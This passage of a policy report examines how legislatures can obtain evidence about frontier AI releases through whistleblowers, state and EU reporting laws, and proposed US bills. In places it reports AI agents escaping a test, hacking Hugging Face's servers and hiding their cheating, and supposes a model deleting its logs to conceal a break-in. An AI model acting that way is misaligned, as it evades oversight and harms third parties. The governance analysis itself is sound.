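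The October dismissals, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them, will have reminded other researchers that they can lose their jobs. That risk is probably the most effective deterrent to speaking out for people who want to stay in the field, since only a handful of companies build frontier models.

### What protects them

A witness who speaks to a committee at Westminster has strong protection inside the UK. Parliamentary privilege prevents British courts from holding the evidence against the witness, and an 1892 Act makes it a crime to punish someone for evidence given in good faith to a parliamentary committee. But the protection covers only what the witness tells the committee, not the same claim repeated to a reporter. It also does not bind American courts, as Ted Kramer found after he handed over Facebook's papers, and most of the people who could tell MPs about a release work in California.

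British employment law protects workers who report certain dangers, including those who report to an MP about matters that an official regulator already oversees. Britain has no regulator for frontier models, so an employee could not be sure that the law would protect a report to an MP about one.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies directly to AI developers. *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers*, published by Tech Policy Press, described the bill as barring retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, such as serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. SB 53 now covers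 employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who overheard that the company had cancelled a test would probably not be covered.

The law also protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not list the state legislature. In November a panel appointed by California's governor recommended extending the protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Every witness in the table above was a former employee when they testified.

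The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff at listed companies such as Meta, but only if their disclosures involve securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of the securities regulator's rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. An employee would have to show, for instance, that the company had misled investors about a model's safety.

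The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who act in good faith, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees the act's main advantage as protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if their employer has broken no law. It would therefore have covered an OpenAI employee who thought a launch was reckless but legal.

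The bill has not yet become law, according to the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Grassley will also lose his committee chair when Democrats take over the Senate, though the bill should survive that better than most because it has sponsors in both parties.

New York City's council is considering giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. A reward could make up for equity that whistleblowers lose by speaking out, but it would also give companies an easy way to attack a witness's motives.

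### Checking an insider's account

Insiders' knowledge goes out of date quickly. Kokotajlo left OpenAI more than two years before it released GPT-6 Astra, so he can't have seen how it decided to release that model. A committee can still use old knowledge to ask for new records. If Kokotajlo can name the people who used to stop research from being published, MPs can ask OpenAI who does that now and what they have held back this year. Coxon's knowledge is more recent, because he resigned three months after Anthropic launched Fable 5. A committee could ask him whether staff had discussed the weaknesses that AISI reportedly found.

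Witnesses also select themselves. If four people from a safety team of 200 raise concerns, they might be the only four who are worried, or they might speak for 150 colleagues who stay quiet to keep their jobs. Kokotajlo and Adler now run or help to lead organisations that work on AI, so they have some professional interest in the subject seeming urgent. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk his equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right.

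The worry seems to extend beyond people who resign. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in July about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation. But the signatories chose themselves too, and someone can want regulation without objecting to any particular release. A committee could get around this by choosing the witnesses itself. It could ask for the names of everyone who signed off on one model's safety tests and interview all of them in private, including those who were happy with the launch.

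Companies will also argue that a witness has left out context, and sometimes they will be right, as Facebook was about the Instagram slide. The company usually holds the rest of the record, so the committee should ask for it. If the company refuses, the committee can reasonably give its complaint less weight. A second witness from another team helps, provided the two didn't get the story from each other.

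An outside evaluator with access to internal records can provide the best corroboration. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published a redacted report. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI. These findings fit Coxon's account of automating his own job, but they do not show whether people still check the code carefully. A committee would need Anthropic's code review records to find that out.

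Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for METR’s full report on 27 November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK office, refused on 4 December because the redacted passages could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

White had a good argument against publishing the passages, but a weaker one against letting eleven MPs read them in private. Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic refuses again, the committee could order White to produce the report, since White works in Britain.

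## Laws that require developers to report: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Liam Byrne had to ask Anthropic for METR's full report because the company had no legal duty to send it to anyone. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report on their models whether or not a legislator asks. But most of the unpublished reports go to an agency, and the legislatures that passed the laws receive very little of what the agencies learn.

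California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois copied many of its definitions almost word for word. All three laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews all this when deciding whether to release a model. The developer chooses the thresholds, but it must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

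This makes it easier for outsiders to raise concerns about a release, because a legislator can compare it with the framework and ask the attorney general to investigate any discrepancy. The developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could release a model under a weaker rule and explain the change afterwards, but legislators would find out about it.

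With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include the summaries in a system card. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, would exclude the sexualised images that Grok produced, however many people they hurt.

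A committee that reads these summaries will learn roughly what it could already learn from a good system card. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish the exact test conditions or any objections from staff. But they can no longer release a model without publishing anything, and they break the law if they make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Publishing a summary therefore carries some legal risk, as testifying under oath does.

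Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. No official approves the redactions beforehand. The five-year rule should help a committee with subpoena power, because the committee will know the missing text still exists.

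### What California learns in confidence

Developers send two further types of report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

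The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury that results from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

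OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under this definition. As far as is known, nobody was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The agents' deception is a stronger reason for a report, since METR found that they had tried for days to hide their cheating. The exception for tests would probably not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability rather than trying to provoke deception. But OpenAI could have argued that the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it would have made the initial judgement itself. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported its July incidents to the state.

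The other confidential report is a summary of any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Large developers send one every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they specify themselves. The Office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

Legislators can get only some of this information. The Office or the attorney general may forward incident reports to the Legislature, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. They may also forward reports from employees the law protects as whistleblowers. The clause that permits forwarding does not mention the internal-use summaries. The public cannot obtain any of these reports through a records request.

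The Legislature is guaranteed only an annual report from the Office with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents, starting on 1 January 2027, and a similar one from the attorney general about employees' reports. Aggregated figures are of little use when they cover only a handful of developers. If the Office reports two incidents, a legislator will not know whether they happened at the same company or whether the models are still on sale. If it reports none, a legislator will not know whether nothing went wrong or developers decided that nothing met the definition of an incident.

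The Office could make its report much more useful, without naming anyone, by giving the time between each incident and its discovery and stating whether the developer later released the model. A committee could also ask to read the original reports in private, since an exemption from public records requests should not by itself prevent that.

### New York's register and 72-hour deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and share the office's running costs. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has long read companies' confidential papers.

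Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the developer's major owners, its addresses and three people whom officials can contact. The developer must renew it at least every two years, and a state office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California has no such register, so its officials have to work out for themselves which companies the state's law covers. New York's register will list companies but not their models, so legislators won't be able to use it to find out what a developer has built but not released.

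New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has happened or learn enough to have a "reasonable belief" that it has. This is better than California's rule because it is faster and because a company cannot delay its report until it finishes investigating. There will still be arguments about when a belief became reasonable. If New York's rule had applied to the OpenAI team that noticed an agent misbehaving in May 2026, and if the behaviour had qualified as an incident, lawyers could have disputed for months whether the 72 hours had begun.

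The New York office may forward both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". This covers more documents than California's clause, but does not name the legislature as a recipient. From 1 January 2028 the office must also send an annual report to the governor and eight leading legislators. Four of these legislators are minority leaders or the senior minority members of committees, so the minority will receive the report without having to ask for it, as House Democrats had to ask for information in Washington. The incident data will again be anonymous and aggregated, but the office can add anything else it considers relevant to safety.

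The office can also make rules that require more reporting, including information about what happened after an incident. If it does, New York's legislators could get better evidence without passing another law.

### Illinois and the annual audit

New York's original bill also required large developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included a similar requirement in SB 315, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to five and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

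Illinois will have its own register and will require incident reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes.

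Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Anthropic's chosen evaluator, Accenture, might not qualify, because the two companies run a joint business group. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether such a partnership counts as one.

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company can therefore black out parts of its own audit before state officials read it. The Act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report, though its drafters seem to have expected them to obtain some, because it exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom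 of information requests.

The audit could show whether a system card left out a bad result, because the auditor can compare the published summary with the underlying records. But the auditor judges compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries, not whether the company should have released the model. A developer could therefore get a good report by following a lax framework. The audit also does not directly cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section of the Act, so an auditor might never check whether the company reported every incident.

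### What the European AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice details how developers can comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement.

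Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the possibility of large-scale harm, send the AI Office a safety framework. When they put such a model on the market, they also send a Model Report with detailed evaluation results and descriptions of what the model can do. They must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially. Kwon and Casper note that the Code lets developers define their own risk levels and decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office may therefore receive detailed evidence that a model has met an undemanding standard.

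A Model Report covers more of what MPs needed to know about GPT-6.1 Astra than anything the American states require. But OpenAI never put Astra on the market, so it would not have had to submit a Model Report to the AI Office.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives them between two and 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

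Unlike the state agencies, the Commission can verify what developers report. Its officials can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. They can also question a company's staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover, and the Commission can impose them for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. A developer with sales of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

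Until August the Commission depended on what companies offered. In the spring OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since begun testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. But The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos ENISA has. If customers use a different one, the results may be of little use in judging the released product.

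The Commission also has few staff to enforce the rules. The Next Web counted 36 in the unit responsible, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 to the AI Office.

### What Members of the European Parliament can obtain

The European Parliament helped write the AI Act, but it has less power than Congress to get information. Its members (MEPs) can put written questions to the Commission, which must answer, and can question officials in committee. They can also set up a committee of inquiry into whether EU law has been applied properly. They cannot force a company to testify or produce documents.

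MEPs can do little when a developer refuses to talk to them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic declined to discuss the cyber risks of its Mythos model with MEPs and ENISA. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that the company blamed the short notice. On 6 May, officials from the Commission, the AI Office and ENISA discussed the model with Parliament's internal market committee. MEPs had to rely on what officials knew, as did the peers who asked about Fable 5 a month later. Parliament can withdraw a company's lobbying passes if it refuses to attend hearings, as it did with Amazon in 2024. This is a mild sanction, though it might worry an AI developer with a lot of lobbying to do in Brussels.

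The AI Act's confidentiality rules require officials to protect trade secrets, source code and the effectiveness of their investigations. MEPs therefore have no automatic right to see a Model Report. They can sometimes see confidential documents by agreement. In 2015, for example, they read papers on trade talks with the United States in a secure room. If a release is disputed, a few MEPs could ask to read the Model Report in the same way.

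MEPs could learn more by asking public questions about the AI Office's own work. They could ask how many Model Reports it has received and how many it found inadequate, or how many serious incidents developers have reported and how many of those reports were late. The answers would contain no company's secrets. They would help MEPs judge whether the AI Office was doing its job, though not whether a particular model was safe.

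The table sets out how information travels under each law.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| **Content of confidential reports** | Incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | Incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | Incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | Frameworks; Model Reports; serious incidents |
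| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Permitted secrecy** | Redactions in published documents; no public access to confidential reports | As in California | As in California, plus redactions in the audit report | Officials must protect trade secrets and investigations |
| **Verification** | No routine outside check | No routine outside check | Annual audit from 2028 | Commission can demand documents, test models and question staff |
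| **What the legislature sees** | Anonymous annual figures from 2027; incident reports if officials forward them | Anonymous annual figures from 2028, sent to eight legislators | Anonymous annual figures by 2029; incident reports if officials forward them; published audits | Answers to questions, and what the Commission chooses to share |

### One incident under four laws

Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that one of its models has been deleting entries from its own activity logs. The model did this to hide that it had broken into the servers of a hospital supplier in Germany. The developer has so far used the model only internally, to write code. Nobody is hurt, and the developer accepts that the deception is a critical safety incident.

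The company must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday 4 March. It must report to the AI Office by Saturday 6 March if the AI Act covers a model that the company has not released, and to California by 16 March. Officials in all four places should therefore know within about two weeks that something serious has happened.

On 3 May the developer releases a version of the model to the public. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments, but none of the three states specifically requires the summary to mention the break-in. By then, no legislature has had a right to see the incident reports. Officials in California or Illinois may have forwarded theirs, and New York's may have done the same if they decided that the legislature counts as a "governmental entity". If officials did not share the reports, legislators in California and New York will first learn of the incident from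 an anonymous entry in the reports due on 1 January 2028, eight months after the launch. Those in Illinois may have to wait until 1 January 2029. An MEP could get a written answer from the Commission in about six weeks, but would need to know about the incident before asking.

If the developer instead decides that the deception did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk", it owes the three states no incident report. The episode might appear in the next quarterly summary of internal-use risk, and an Illinois auditor might notice it in 2028. The EU's rules would work better here, because the break-in could itself count as a serious cybersecurity breach, whatever the deception showed about catastrophic risk.

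### The Commission's first cases

The July 2026 containment failures have come closest to really testing these laws. Both companies told the Commission about them before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. When House Democrats asked OpenAI in August whether it had told any government agency, it named none in its reply.

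In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The companies answered, and on 6 November the AI Office sent more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, how many of them had occurred in Europe and which models were involved.

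Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the second request to reporters in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

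This is the best early evidence on compliance, and it is mixed. The companies filed reports and answered questions. But three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, it was still asking how many incidents there had been, a question House Democrats had asked OpenAI in August. Reports about single incidents do not show the total unless the developer has searched for all of them, which Anthropic did only after OpenAI's disclosure. A legislature could require developers to search their test records every quarter and report how many runs they searched and how many incidents they found. There is even less evidence from California, where confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from checking whether any developer filed an incident report in 2026.

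Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December but perhaps not until January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information. It was still assessing the replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

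*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies. They argue that it covers models on the market, not models a company is still testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

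The Act has two relevant exemptions. The first covers AI built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model used to speed up commercial development should not qualify. The second covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. They argue that a company that uses a model for its own work has usually put it into service and so lost this exemption.

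That argument would be strong against a coding agent that a company's engineers use every day. It is weaker against OpenAI, whose agents escaped during a test, and weakest for the internal research model, which OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the test met that description once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI would no doubt answer that it had never meant to test in real-world conditions.

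If the official's reading is right, the AI Office could examine how a developer contains its models only after one had escaped and done damage in Europe. A company with equally poor containment whose models had done no damage there would not have to explain itself. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is more promising because the Code calls for developers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so the case would depend less on where the agents ended up.

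Formal proceedings could make scrutiny harder for MEPs in the short term, because officials would have a good reason not to discuss the evidence. The proceedings might also anger President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. But the Commission would be investigating the developers' conduct and could fine them, a power neither Casar nor Senator Hawley had.

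### Models that stay inside the company

Reporting under the American laws also depends heavily on whether a model is publicly released. Because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, California did not require a release report. If OpenAI used Astra internally and assessed the catastrophic risks of doing so, it had to send a summary of that assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but legislators have no right to see it.

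In a paper that predates the Illinois law, Kwon and Casper identify three problems with how American and European rules treat internal deployment. One is that the rules are unclear about when they apply. California and New York require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. A developer could therefore give a model to 50 engineers for a month and still call this a trial rather than extensive use.

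Internal models also change continuously. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then adjusts daily and connects to new tools in February. By March it may be able to do far more, but the company might consider each change too small to report. The next quarterly summary would cover a model quite different from the one the company assessed.

The third problem is that regulators cannot find out for themselves which models exist. Customers, researchers and competitors all examine a public model, but outsiders seldom see an internal one. The states receive summaries rather than the underlying test data. For a purely internal model, the EU's AI Office receives a general framework and perhaps an incident report, but no Model Report. It can ask for more only if it already knows about the model.

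These gaps matter for public releases too. Developers increasingly use their best internal models to build the next public ones, so a fault in an internal model could affect a public one before any official knows about either model. Internal models may also have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems than public ones.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether staff rely on it for important work or whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. Those duties would apply to the right models, but officials would have to trust the company's description. A law could instead apply to any model that is run with more than a set amount of total computing power. Officials could check that more easily, but the law might cover a harmless model and leave out a dangerous one. A legislature could sensibly use the computing threshold to decide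 which models a company must list, and then ask about the work each one does. A committee could at least use the list to work out what to ask for.

An Illinois auditor could also look inside the company, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff and examine governance records and how a company allocates computing power. They would add reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and have an audit's conclusions lapse once the facts behind them change. Illinois requires one audit a year, so a report from March could still be on the company's website in November, after several new models had come out.

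The developer will also choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose limits on staff moving between audit firms and developers, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and a public body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Illinois has banned financial interests and fees that depend on results, but its Act contains none of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose.

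### Security, trade secrets and paperwork

Developers can reasonably object to sending governments more detail. The most capable internal models are attractive targets for spies, and an office that held detailed reports on all of them would be too. A state emergency agency is unlikely to protect its files as well as an intelligence service can. Some of the information would also be valuable to competitors. Kwon and Casper accept these concerns but point out that regulators of banking, nuclear power and medicines already examine secret material without publishing it.

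The security argument is mainly about who keeps the documents. Illinois lets auditors read sensitive material on a developer's premises without copying it, and a law could give a regulator's staff, or a few legislators, access on the same terms. Security seems a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a company reported an incident 20 days late, since knowing this is unlikely to help a spy or a competitor.

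Complying with four sets of rules also burdens developers, but the burden is limited because the three states ask for nearly the same facts and let developers use their system cards as release reports. An engineering team dealing with an escaped model might still have to help with four reports in 15 days. Strict rules on internal models could do more damage. If every experiment required an assessment, researchers might run fewer of them, including experiments meant to make models safer.

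To limit duplication, the states allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, if one exists and the state has approved it. New York would still require the developer to send it a copy of each federal report at the same time, but California and Illinois would not. If Congress passed such a rule and the reports went only to the federal government, legislators in California and Illinois could lose even their anonymous annual figures.

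## Bills that act without waiting for the developers' data

Under the reporting laws, legislators specify what developers must disclose and then wait for the information. Some members of Congress would rather impose strict rules first. One proposal would stop a company from releasing a model until it had handed over evidence, another would make the company pay for any harm, and a third would ban the most advanced systems.

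### Evidence before release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models. Like the three state laws, it covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, including code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day it broke the rules.

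The bill requires evidence before release but sets no pass mark. If a model did terribly in the department's tests, its developer could still release it the next day, provided the company had cooperated. The regulator that MPs have proposed in Britain, by contrast, could block a launch.

It would still give officials far more information than the state laws do. The duty to cooperate begins when a developer takes steps to start a training run, whether or not it releases the model. If GPT-6.1 Astra was above the threshold, the department could have demanded the weights and run its own tests after OpenAI shelved the model.

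Members of Congress would get less information. The Energy Secretary would have to send them a plan for permanent oversight, including an analysis of the test results, within 360 days and update it every year. But the testing would be classified, and the bill doesn't require a report to Congress on each model. Members might therefore learn about trends across the industry without finding out how a particular model did.

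Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding. That is a serious weakness, because the bill calls for testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers, who are expensive to hire. The same review argues that a duty to disclose, backed by fines, is effectively regulation and would soon lead to formal regulation. The sponsors are fairly open about this, since they ask the department to recommend licensing rules and even to consider nationalisation.

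The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the two senators introduced it. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no further action. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Payment for harm

At his subcommittee's September hearing, Hawley argued that AI developers, like other manufacturers, should have to pay when a faulty product hurts someone. Krishnan reports that this position puts Hawley at odds with much of his party. Hawley had already sponsored a bill along these lines, the AI LEAD Act, with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. The bill would let people sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn, but it had not become law by the time of the hearing.

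Under a liability rule, legislators don't need to know how dangerous a model is. The developer knows more about that than they do, and it would have to weigh the damages it might owe against the profit from launching.

Lawsuits also bring out documents, as Six4Three's suit against Facebook did, but how many they bring out depends on the legal test. If the injured person must show that the developer was careless, the court has to examine what the safety team knew and who approved the launch. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful, so its internal discussions matter much less. Krishnan says Hawley wants strict liability. This test would give developers a stronger reason to be careful, but Congress might learn less about how they make decisions.

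A developer can also settle the case to keep embarrassing emails private. Somebody has to suffer a loss before anyone can sue. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI might have owed little more than the cost of the clean-up. At the other extreme, a company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, and would have little financial reason to worry about the rest.

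### Prohibition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

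Work on other advanced models would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, or deploy unreleased ones. The threshold for coverage is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

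After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). It would also have to submit its plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet. Some people who broke the law recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years.

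The plans would be the most valuable new information, because officials would learn about a model before it existed. But the ban on precursor traits could reduce what officials learn. If possessing a system with one of those traits is a crime, a company that tests for the trait may create evidence against itself. Prosecutors could argue that refusing to test was reckless, but a company worried about prosecution might still choose not to test.

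Both versions of the bill are in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress, and Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor of the bill, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda on the first day.

### Why a harsh rule can draw out information

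When a contract leaves something out, courts usually supply the term that most people would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes supply a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal what it knows to get a different one. They called such a rule a "penalty default".

In the English case Hadley v Baxendale (1854), a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill stood idle. The court did not make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no way of knowing that a delay would be so costly. After that ruling, a miller with a lot to lose had a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier could then take more care or charge more.

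For AI, the equivalent rule would bar a developer from releasing a model until it discloses what it knows. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why people with private information might disclose it even without such a rule. They wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it.

Suppose that ten developers each have a different risk score from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Each developer knows its score, can prove it, and wants legislators to think it is low. Legislators assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones, so a developer discloses its score if it is lower than that average.

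| Developers still silent | Their average score | Who discloses next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 to 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 8 | 6 and 7 |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Once the safest five developers have disclosed their scores, legislators think worse of those that stay silent, so the developers with scores of 6 and 7 gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score is silent, and legislators can then infer its score.

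This works because each developer improves its own position by disclosing. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a company that cooperates may release its model. A law on failure to warn creates some of the same incentive, because a developer that warns its users may owe less later. But the Sanders–Casar pause would end only when the department was ready, so a developer with excellent evidence would wait as long as everyone else. Its evidence would help only after the pause, when the department began to approve models one at a time.

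### Where the argument fails for AI

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers could prove what they said. If developers can announce a score without proving it, all ten will announce a 1 and legislators will learn nothing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want anyone who calls a system safe to specify what would show that it was unsafe. Outsiders could then check the claim, but they would still need access to the model. Outside audits or the Department of Energy's tests could provide that access.

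Developers may also not know their own scores. OpenAI and Anthropic both learned late what their agents had done during tests, and Anthropic has since added a fourth incident to its original three, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

Developers with bad test results can stay silent if outsiders can't tell them apart from developers that haven't run the tests, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose the example also includes ten developers that have not tested their models, cannot prove that they haven't, and would also average 5.5 if they did. The developers with scores of 1 to 5 still disclose. The average among the silent developers then rises only to about 6.3, so the developer with a 6 discloses as well. That raises the average to about 6.4, so the developer with a 7 is better off staying silent. The four worst models therefore remain hidden among the ten untested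 ones. A legislature could expose them by requiring every developer to run the same tests.

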